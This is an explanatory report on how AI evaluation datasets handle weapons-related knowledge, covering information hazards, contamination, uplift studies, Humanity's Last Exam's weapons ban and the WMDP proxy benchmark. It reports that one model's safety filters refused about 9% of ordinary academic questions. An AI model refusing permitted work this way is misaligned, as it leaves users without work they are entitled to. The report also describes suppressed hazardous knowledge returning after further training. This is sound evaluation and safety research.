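# Keeping weapons and other dangerous subjects out of AI evaluation datasets

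## Why a test question can itself be dangerous

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Well-known benchmarks contain school mathematics problems, programming exercises or graduate-level science questions. Governments and AI companies now want to know whether a model could help a person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or break into computer networks. An ability that could materially help someone cause harm on that scale is called a dangerous capability, and several companies have made the release of new models depend on tests for such capabilities.

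A reader can learn about weapons from a good test question printed beside its correct answer. Some test writers therefore leave the subject out. Others ask about related but safer knowledge, or write the hazardous questions and show them to almost nobody. With each approach, they give up some information about what the model can do.

### Why most tests are public

Anyone can download most benchmarks, including the answers. Developers usually make them public so that different teams can run the same test, reproduce one another's results and build on them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Cruz and Aji (2026) point out in *LLM Olympiad* that outsiders who cannot see the tasks struggle to work out why a score changed or what it means.

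Cruz and Aji give an example of outside checking that revealed a difference between two models. Researchers cleaned up the faulty items in GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original set, but on the cleaned set Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The two models would still look equal if the questions had been secret.

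Keeping tests of hazardous knowledge private also held back research on how to remove that knowledge from models, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

### Information hazards

The case against publishing rests on the philosophical concept of an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk of harm from spreading true information, whether the information causes the harm itself or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, in which the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Even pointing to something already known can be an attention hazard, because an adversary has many possible ways of doing harm and singling out the potent ones shortens the search.

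Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied the idea to biology. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. They doubt that anyone can draw a clear line around the harmful part, so they offer ways to judge the degree of hazard. Information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. Where an attack needs several pieces of information, each piece matters less when more of the others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. The hazard also depends on the likely readers. Publishing an easy insight adds little risk if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they will probably find it on their own, but many unsophisticated attackers might never find it without help.

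Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discussed the then-recent laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Specialists learned little from it because other scientists had already assembled far larger genomes, but the news coverage explained its implications to everyone else. Esvelt argued that each new citation of a public hazard adds to a "tragedy of the commons" by making dangerous details easier to find, and deliberately left citations out of the paragraph on that subject.

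Both papers recognize that secrecy can do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. The restriction also excluded most of the people who could have developed one. When other laboratories did receive samples, their results contradicted the original findings on how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it. The scientists had overestimated the danger, and secrecy had delayed the discovery of their error.

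Li and colleagues cite both papers and apply the argument to AI tests. They argue that a dataset built directly from sensitive information would let attackers do more.

### How a published question could do harm

The most obvious danger is that a reader can learn a fact from the answer key. If the fact is in textbooks, the reader gains little by the standard of Lewis and colleagues, but still gains something, because experts have checked the key and the reader no longer has to sort good sources from bad ones. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question also carry some information, since a careful author picks mistakes that people really make. Questions about tacit knowledge can't be defended on the grounds that "it is all public anyway". Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing or from colleagues, so a question about it may put into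 print something that no source contained before.

A reader can also learn from the choice of questions without seeing any answers. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and most of it remains even when every individual fact is public. Better tests increase the hazard. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, recommends that a benchmark's tasks match the individual steps on a path to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could manage the whole path. This is a sound way to measure risk, but if the tasks are published carelessly, they also give readers a list of the steps. The worry has some historical support. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. Funders take the hazard seriously even for questions without answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk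 Challenges* (December 2025) describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats whose release was waiting for an information hazard review.

The remaining route is through later models, because developers train them on text from the web, which includes published test questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the newest evidence, tested four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with correct answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a graduate-level science test, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set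 of programming problems. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's base model reproduced nothing from GPQA-Main and lost only 1.5 points on average, so contamination on this scale is avoidable.

When the facts in a test are already public, such leaks do far more damage to the test than to public safety. Training text does supply hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after filtering out documents on dual-use biology, and the filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of related knowledge. The team then tried to restore the knowledge with further training on about 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, but the filtered models were substantially resistant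 to this. A few thousand multiple-choice questions come to perhaps one million tokens. They are unlikely to teach a model a field, although the ERNIE result shows that a model can memorise the particular answers.

A model with web search can use the questions without having trained on them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when the text they were given contained it. Wang and colleagues tested AI research agents on medical questions and found that the agents' searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older public dataset. Agents that found a leaked answer were right more than 95% of the time, though the leaks changed overall scores by at most 4%.

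### Knowledge, refusal and uplift

A model may score badly on a weapons test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. Developers train models to refuse, but a user who gets round the refusal can still get the knowledge from the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, therefore lists knowledge benchmarks and refusal tests as different kinds of evaluation.

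Even a clean measurement of a model's knowledge doesn't fully show whether it could help an attacker. Li and colleagues draw conclusions only from low scores on their test. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

Refusal tests need a different sort of dataset, made of requests, and scoring them takes judgement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) points out that such a test has no single correct answer. It pairs fictional high-risk scenarios with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, which mention viruses and toxins and so can trigger a crude safeguard. A model that refused everything would do well on the scenarios but be useless to a working biologist.

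Governments usually most want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with other resources, such as web search alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should centre on uplift and that it relies too heavily on static benchmarks. Measuring uplift requires human participants. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and outside specialists, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans as an exercise. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Subject experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure the model gave expert-level instruction across the CBRN domains,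 but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. An evaluation based only on the quality of the model's answers would therefore have raised concern about too many domains.

The gap can also depend on the user's skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet the models alone often outperformed novices using them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds that uplift so far appears mainly in digital work and much less in laboratory work.

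What a dataset must contain depends on what it is meant to measure. A refusal test doesn't need an answer key, which removes the most direct route to harm, but it reveals almost nothing about what the model knows. Questions on general virology are safe to publish and measure knowledge, but they can't test refusal because a model has no reason to refuse them. In an uplift study, the task may be only a sentence long, and the material that needs guarding is what the participants write.

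### What to ask, and who may see it

*ABC-Bench* states the aim of the field, which is to measure dual-use capabilities "while minimizing information hazards". A test author pursuing this aim has two separate decisions to make.

A test author can ask the hazardous question itself or leave the subject out, which is called exclusion. A middle option is the proxy question, which tests safer knowledge that is expected to correlate with the hazardous kind. The WMDP benchmark consists of proxy questions. Moving away from the real subject weakens construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

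The other decision is how widely to share the test. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes datasets that are fully public, public without their answers, open to researchers only, and closed. Restricted access, where only vetted people or organisations may see or run a test, is close to Lewis and colleagues' suggestion of verifying who obtains hazardous information. It lets the author keep the questions as precise as possible, but loses the benefit of outside checking. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even gated datasets may reach training data through collections assembled from other collections.

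Authors can publish some parts of a dataset and restrict others. The release plan for *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of what models disclose about biomedical hazards, makes the scoring rubric and sanitised descriptions of the scenarios public and restricts the more sensitive material. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing even one example item from a private test gives readers valuable insight into it while preserving many of the benefits of keeping it private.

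### A worked example

Suppose a company will release a model next month unless test results justify holding it back. Someone proposes a test of fifty questions about a difficult stage in making a weapon. Let *p* be the chance that the result rightly changes the company's decision, *B* the harm avoided if it does, and *c* the harm from the extra help the questions give attackers. The questions are worth having if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*.

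If *B* is 100 units and *p* is 10% with the real questions, the questions are worth 10 units. Publishing them with their answers does 15 units of harm. The net result is −5, so the company would do better with no test.

Exclusion scores 0 because it neither helps nor harms. A public set of proxy questions tracks the hazardous knowledge imperfectly, which lowers *p* to 6%, but it helps attackers by only 1 unit, so it scores 5. Restricted access keeps the real questions, but fewer people run them and outsiders cannot catch errors, so *p* is 8%. A 10% chance of a leak subtracts 1.5 units on average, and vetting and secure computers subtract another 3. Restricted access therefore scores 3.5, and the proxy questions score highest.

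Proxy questions stop being the best option if models improve until they all score near the top, a state known as saturation. The proxy score then changes hardly any decisions. With *p* at 1%, the proxy set has no net value, and restricted access is the best course.

Exclusion is the best option when no release decision depends on the score. That is probably true of a broad academic test such as Humanity's Last Exam, which bans weapons questions. If every *p* falls to a twentieth of its initial value, exclusion is better than all the other options.

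| Situation | Publish real questions | Exclude | Publish proxy questions | Restrict real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company will act on the result | −5 | 0 | **5** | 3.5 |
| The same, but the proxy test is saturated | −5 | 0 | 0 | **3.5** |
| No release decision depends on the score | −14.5 | **0** | −0.7 | −4.1 |

Open publication can also be the best option. If the facts were familiar and the choice of topics obvious, so that the real questions gave attackers only 2 units of help, publishing them would be worth 8 in the first situation, more than any alternative.

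The main weakness of the sum is that nobody can measure *c* well. Lewis and colleagues advise treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. The case for caution also grows with time, because as contamination spreads, a published question becomes less likely to change a decision but remains available to help an attacker. A restricted set can become public by accident and cannot be made private again, so the chance of a leak deserves as much attention as the questions. On the figures above, restricting the real questions is better than leaving them out only if that chance is below one in three.

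## Humanity's Last Exam: a ban on weapons questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a public benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, 41% of them in mathematics. Its organisers are the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. By 2024 the leading models were scoring close to the maximum on the tests researchers normally used to compare them, so the organisers wanted a harder one.

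In September 2024, CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the resulting paper. Contributors had to send original questions that a non-expert could not answer with a quick search. The last rule, headed "Weaponization Restrictions", barred questions "related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyberweapons, or virology". Scale AI published the same rule.

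Read literally, that sentence would rule out all of chemistry and biology. The organisers clearly meant weapons, since the finished exam has hundreds of questions in those two subjects. But they did exclude the entire scientific field of virology.

### Reasons for the ban

The call for questions gives no reason for the restriction. Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* mentions that some unnamed people thought weapons "too dangerous for AI to study". If the fear was that models would learn about weapons from the exam, it was probably exaggerated, because only some of the exam's few thousand short questions would have been about weapons.

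The exam's other rules provide a better reason for the ban. Contributors had to write original questions whose answers nobody could easily look up, and attach detailed solutions. The organisers might have paid $5,000 for a weapons question that met these requirements, and it would almost inevitably have been hazardous by the standard of Lewis and colleagues.

Weapons questions would also have given developers an incentive to make their models more knowledgeable about weapons. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark as an implicit competition among model developers, and companies advertise their scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

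Although weapons questions were banned from Humanity's Last Exam, CAIS also helped build two tests of hazardous or dual-use knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a test of practical virology.

### A narrower rule in the paper

The published paper words the ban differently. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prohibits content related to "weapons of mass destruction". The version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), has the same wording. People do not usually count malicious software as a weapon of mass destruction, and virology is not a weapon, so someone who read only the paper would think the exam could include both.

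Neither version explains the change. The organisers may have shortened the rule for publication or relaxed it in practice. Contributors who answered the original call saw the broader rule, so it is safer to assume that the exam measures neither virology nor cyberweapons.

### Where the ban took effect

Contributors first tested each question on several leading models, and the organisers accepted it only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored these and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers picked the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private to check whether a model had memorised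 the public ones.

The ban took effect mainly before review, when contributors decided what to write. Phan and colleagues print the reviewer instructions for both rounds, and neither set mentions weapons or virology. Reviewers could discard a question as out of scope, and the *Nature* paper describes the final approval as a check on whether questions met the submission criteria, which included the ban. Reviewers could therefore stop some questions that broke the rule, but they had to remember it without being reminded by their instructions. The organisers do not report how many questions they rejected for this reason.

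It made sense to apply the ban so early, because contributors sent their questions to several companies' models before any human reviewer saw them. If reviewers had enforced the ban later, they would have kept a dangerous question out of the published exam, but only after it had reached those companies and up to three reviewers.

The difficulty check also means that lifting the ban would not have produced a good weapons test. The organisers would have rejected any weapons question that models could already answer, and those are the questions a government would most want to know about. The remaining questions would have covered only what models did not yet know in late 2024.

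The organisers could in principle have put hazardous questions in the private set, but they used it only to detect memorisation. Phan and colleagues later assembled a second private set from questions that arrived after the first release. The process was also badly suited to secrecy because nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions took part.

### The cost of excluding virology

The exam still covers a good deal of related science, including microbiology, immunology and molecular biology. Biology and medicine account for 11% of the questions (about 275) and chemistry for 7% (about 175). Doing well on them requires much of the background knowledge that a virologist needs.

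However, the boundary is unclear. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus belongs to immunology but is also "related to" virology, so a cautious contributor might have left it out while another might have submitted it.

A ban on a whole field is easier to apply because nobody has to decide which parts of it are harmful. A mathematician helping to run the exam could recognise most virology questions without being able to tell which were dangerous.

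The ban also keeps a great deal of legitimate science out of the exam. Virologists develop vaccines and antiviral drugs, design diagnostic tests and track outbreaks. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* calls expert help with laboratory problems inherently dual-use. AI is already common in this work. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, in categories that include vaccine design and viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A vaccine researcher can't use Humanity's Last Exam to directly compare how well general-purpose models understand viruses, and a model's confident mistakes about viruses don't lower its score.

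### Can a general score fill the gap?

Humanity's Last Exam bans weapons questions, so its scores don't directly measure what a model knows about weapons. But models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others, so the score might still allow a reasonable guess about a model's weapons knowledge.

Ren and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on twelve general benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into one number, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ (the first principal component). This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. They then compared the models' ranking by this number with their ranking on WMDP, the set of proxy questions about hazardous knowledge. They measured the agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical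 and 0 when they are unrelated.

The published correlations are negative, for example −87.5% for biology, because Ren and colleagues count a model as safer when it knows less. With the sign reversed, they show how closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability and the amount of computing used in training:

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
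|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These figures are high. Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 0.815, and those tests are meant to measure much the same thing.

Still, the agreement partly reflects the choice of models, which ranged from a very small one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its day. Almost any two tests will put models that far apart in the same order. When the models are closer together, the correlation falls. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the spread of ability in a narrower group as a fraction of the original spread, the correlation in the narrower group is:

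*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If *r* is 0.875, as for biology, the expected correlation is about 0.67 among models with half the original spread of ability and about 0.41 among models with a quarter of it. These numbers are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. A company deciding whether to release a new model usually wants to compare it with its closest rivals, and the general score is least informative for that comparison.

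Some of the agreement also came from overlapping subject matter. One of the twelve general benchmarks, MMLU, includes virology questions, and another consists of questions from medical examinations. Humanity's Last Exam leaves out virology and gives far more weight to mathematics, so its scores may follow WMDP scores less closely.

### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated this calculation for hazardous knowledge with the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The newer evidence is less direct, but most of it supports the same conclusion.

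Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives an example from a single family of models. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro across the board, Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests. The new model did significantly better than any earlier Gemini model on the external biology and chemistry benchmarks, which included WMDP. The general improvement was a sensible reason to test for hazardous knowledge directly, since the two are correlated.

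The research organisation Epoch AI has compared a larger and more recent group of general benchmarks, none of which tested hazardous knowledge. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, a problem that also affects the 2024 study.

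Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why the scores rise together. One underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or many separate abilities may improve together only because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch leans slightly towards the second explanation. After removing the general trend, it found that Anthropic's Claude models were relatively strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at advanced mathematics, which fits the company's known priorities. Epoch admits that this is not strong evidence.

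If the first explanation is right, it would be hard to build a very capable model that knew little about weapons, and a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would itself be reason to suspect that a model had hazardous knowledge. If the second is right, a developer could add or remove hazardous knowledge with little effect on the general score.

Even when two sets of scores rise together, they may reflect different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found a correlation of 0.50 between a test of refusal and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. But when the researchers looked at the models' answers to individual questions, a separate trait for each test explained the pattern better than the correlation would suggest. This example does not involve weapons knowledge, but it shows that a correlation between total scores can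 reveal little about what a model gets right.

### Models that break the pattern

The correlation describes how typical models compare with one another. It is a poor guide to a model trained in an unusual way.

O'Brien and colleagues built filtered models that knew little about dual-use biology but did about as well as ordinary models on unrelated tasks. Anyone who judged the filtered models by a general score would have overestimated their hazardous knowledge.

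The error can go the other way with a specialised model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and cautions that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Many of the systems in Epoch's biology database are specialised in this way. The most common starting point for them is a family of models that process protein sequences, and a model that does not read English questions cannot take Humanity's Last Exam. Some of these systems predict the properties of pathogens, which is more relevant to the danger than most of the exam's biology questions are.

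Specialisation does not always increase the risk. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta tested one of its programming models on chemistry and biology. The model consistently did no better than other open models of similar ability, and sometimes did worse. This result is reassuring, but Meta had to run the hazard tests to get it.

Other organisations also measure biology separately. SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated by the same method as Epoch's general index but from biology tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes results on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. All the models compared beat the human experts, scoring from 48.3% to 61%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. General rankings are of little help in distinguishing models this close together.

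The ban therefore leaves a blind spot, though a smaller one than the ban alone would suggest. A big rise in general ability is good evidence that an ordinary general-purpose model's hazardous knowledge has risen too, but it is weak evidence for a filtered or specialised model. People who see only the score may not know which kind of model it is.

### What the highest scores imply

Scores on the exam have risen quickly. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 25.3%. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 53%, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports as the highest score up to that time. Stronger models have come out since. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that by October 2026 the testing company had moved the original exam to its list of older evaluations and was using a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

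A perfect score may not be possible. When Phan and colleagues had experts check the public answers, the experts disagreed with about 15% of them overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

Claude Fable 5 probably knows much more of the science behind weapons than GPT-4o did, given its score of 53%. The score provides no estimate of how many weapons questions the model could answer. It also doesn't show that the model could guide someone through practical work, because every exam question has a short answer that a computer can check. The *Nature* paper cautions that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could carry out research independently.

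Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, even though the organisers had banned questions about weapons. Anthropic had added safeguards for potentially harmful questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and these evidently blocked ordinary academic questions too. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions instead. If the testers had counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score would have been between 44% and 53%.

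*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' general ability with their safety scores in biology and suggested that hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse may be independent. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 stepped in for Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks across its whole set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions. The two models' combined score is therefore least informative about Fable 5's own knowledge in some of the subjects closest to the banned ones.

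## The WMDP benchmark: asking about knowledge close to the danger

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark six months before they banned weapons questions from Humanity's Last Exam. WMDP consists entirely of proxy questions, which come as close to weapons as the two organizations thought safe, and anyone can download them with their answers.

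The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Despite the name, it has none on nuclear or radiological weapons. Li and colleagues put the cost at more than $200,000, or about $55 a question. Their first announced version had 4,157 questions, but they cut 489 before the paper appeared at a machine learning conference in July 2024.

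### Why a public test

AI companies and governments were already writing tests of hazardous abilities, but they kept them private, which hindered outside research. Li and colleagues also thought these tests were too narrow. Each covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a model could fail a test and still be able to help someone using a different route. Li and colleagues wanted a broad test that any researcher could run automatically.

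The question writers also wanted a target for unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They therefore chose mainly offensive knowledge, because a model that forgot laboratory safety would lose knowledge that protects people. This was hard in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need to know much the same things.

### Three levels of hazard

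The question writers began with threat models, which are descriptions of the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, the steps are choosing a threat, designing, building and testing it, and then releasing it. They then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality.

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels, labelled green, yellow and red. Green is general science, such as basic cell biology. Red is information that would directly help someone build a weapon. Yellow lies in between and includes expert-level virology and the skills that come before finding flaws in software. WMDP consists of yellow questions. If the approach works, a model's score on them indicates how much red knowledge it has, and a developer can remove the yellow and red knowledge while keeping the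 green.

A yellow question can relate to red knowledge in three ways. It may concern a precursor, which a person would learn on the way to the hazardous knowledge. For example, published research on altered pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones. It may concern a neighbour, which is a less sensitive part of the same topic. Synthesis in chemistry, for instance, includes questions at many levels of hazard, and the writers chose some near the boundary. Or it may concern a component, such as one part of a piece of malicious software.

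Questions about precursors and components support stronger conclusions than questions about neighbouring knowledge. If a piece of knowledge is necessary for an attack, a model without it cannot supply everything an attacker needs. But a model can easily know one chemical fact and not a closely related one, so questions about neighbouring knowledge are useful only if the two kinds of knowledge usually occur together, which has to be shown by experiment.

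The mix of questions also affects what a score means. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 are on general knowledge, so nearly a third of the chemistry score reflects background science. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions are about finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them. Li and colleagues focused on this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack and because they expected AI to help with it most.

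### Screening the questions

The organisers first asked experts to flag any question that seemed sensitive, and immediately dropped the flagged ones. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so for each question in those subjects, two more experts judged whether it gave away sensitive information. After this review, 1,681 biology and chemistry questions remained.

Outside lawyers then helped check the dataset against two sets of US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods and know-how. Both apply to technical information as well as physical goods, and people in any country can read a dataset on the open web. The legal review was separate from the experts' assessment of whether publishing was safe.

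The review was serious, but the experts who flagged questions used their own ideas of what was risky, so the line between yellow and red depends partly on who the reviewers were. Checking questions one at a time also cannot catch a hazard that comes from the whole collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark might serve as a "roadmap for malicious use", and they left out some areas of dual-use biology because even listing them in public seemed unwise.

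Li and colleagues were especially cautious about release, the last step in the biological chain. Some questions on historical weapons programmes touch on it, but the team added nothing further on the release of pandemic pathogens, so a biology score provides little information about that step. By contrast, 65 of the chemistry questions (16%) concern deployment.

Some of the material connected with WMDP is not public. Li and colleagues assembled a collection of biology papers for unlearning research, including those the questions are based on. O'Brien and colleagues, who later used the collection, say that researchers have to register or apply for access. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the documents that their own filter had removed from training data.

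### Testing the proxy on 122 private questions

Experts removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information. Li and colleagues kept them as a private set and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy.

For this, Li and colleagues needed a model whose hazardous knowledge they could change. They took Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and applied RMU, their own unlearning method. RMU trains the model further on both hazardous and ordinary text. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's internal signals so far from their normal values that later stages of processing cannot use them, while on ordinary text it keeps the signals as they were. They did not train the model on the test questions.

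Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the public biology questions correctly. Afterwards it got 31.2% right, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Both times, it scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The result does count for something. If unlearning had removed only the public knowledge, the model would have stayed near 64% on the private set while falling to 31% on the public one, and nobody could have missed a gap of more than 30 points. But 122 questions are too few to detect a moderate gap. The 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is approximately:

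1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *n* at 122, the margin is 8.5 percentage points when *p* is 0.637 and 8.2 points when *p* is 0.312. It is largest, at 8.9 points, when *p* is 0.5. The public score also has a margin, about 2.6 points before unlearning, so the margin for the difference between the two scores is roughly 9 points. Even if Zephyr-7B knew 5 or 6 points more of the sensitive material than of the public material, this experiment probably would not have detected the difference.

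Li and colleagues also tested only one model, Zephyr-7B, in two versions that share the same original training. A larger private set would not have solved this problem. A company that uses WMDP wants to know whether a model that scores higher than another developer's model also has more hazardous knowledge. To find out, someone would have to run both sets of questions on many models with different training data.

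The way Li and colleagues produced the low score further weakens the test. The hazardous text they used for unlearning included the papers used to write the public biology questions. The private questions were written through the same process, so many of them probably drew on the same papers. If so, unlearning would lower both scores even if the two kinds of knowledge were only loosely connected in ordinary models.

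Unlearning also removed a good deal of harmless knowledge. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology section of MMLU, a general academic benchmark, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would produce. Its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Scores on an ordinary virology quiz would therefore have fallen along with those on the private set, so the experiment cannot show that WMDP is a better guide to hazardous knowledge than introductory virology questions.

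Finally, the private questions come from the border between the yellow and red levels, and probably not from the most dangerous part of red. Their writers expected them to appear in a public test and presumably avoided the worst material from the start. Reviewers later withdrew these questions, which have the same multiple-choice form as the public ones.

Li and colleagues describe no such test for chemistry or cybersecurity, and the biology result does not carry over to those subjects. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8% after they removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the model.

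### What a low score assumes

Li and colleagues' rule of drawing conclusions only from low scores is a sensible way to use a proxy, but it depends on some assumptions.

One is that the test brings out what the model knows. Refusals are not much of a problem. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as its answer, so the model could not refuse. Meta's preparedness team let models write out their answers, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records refusals from only one of the four models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 0.6% of biology questions and 1.7% of chemistry questions. The questions are evidently mild enough that models rarely refuse to answer them.

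It is harder to tell whether knowledge is absent or only suppressed. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' internal signals, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But when they unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from a related model and then trained it on text about hacking, its score recovered. O'Brien and colleagues found that another suppression method, circuit breaking, quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Their own models, which had been trained without most of the hazardous text, did not regain the knowledge in this way. Two models with the same low score can therefore present quite different risks, especially if the developer publishes the weights (the full set of parameters) so that anyone can train the model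 further.

A low score is also less reassuring if the model can search the web, since even the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could use facts given in their prompts.

The greatest difficulty comes from using one test as both a measure and a target. A model that has not undergone unlearning might have yellow and red knowledge in similar proportions. A developer who removes knowledge until the WMDP score falls changes that proportion, so the score no longer provides the same evidence. Li and colleagues warn that testing on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Two years later, in their review of AI and biosecurity, Chan and colleagues also noted that a lower score does not show that hazardous abilities are completely or robustly gone.

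Li and colleagues were not alarmed by high scores because a model may be unable to use its knowledge. That was a fair description of most models in early 2024, but it is much less reassuring now that models routinely carry out long technical tasks on their own. A high score is still ambiguous, but increasingly because the questions are flawed.

### Answers a model can guess

O'Brien and colleagues discovered how serious those faults were while preparing *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment that filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed key terms from the WMDP biology papers and discarded any document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They planned to judge success largely by low WMDP scores, so they first checked what those scores measured.

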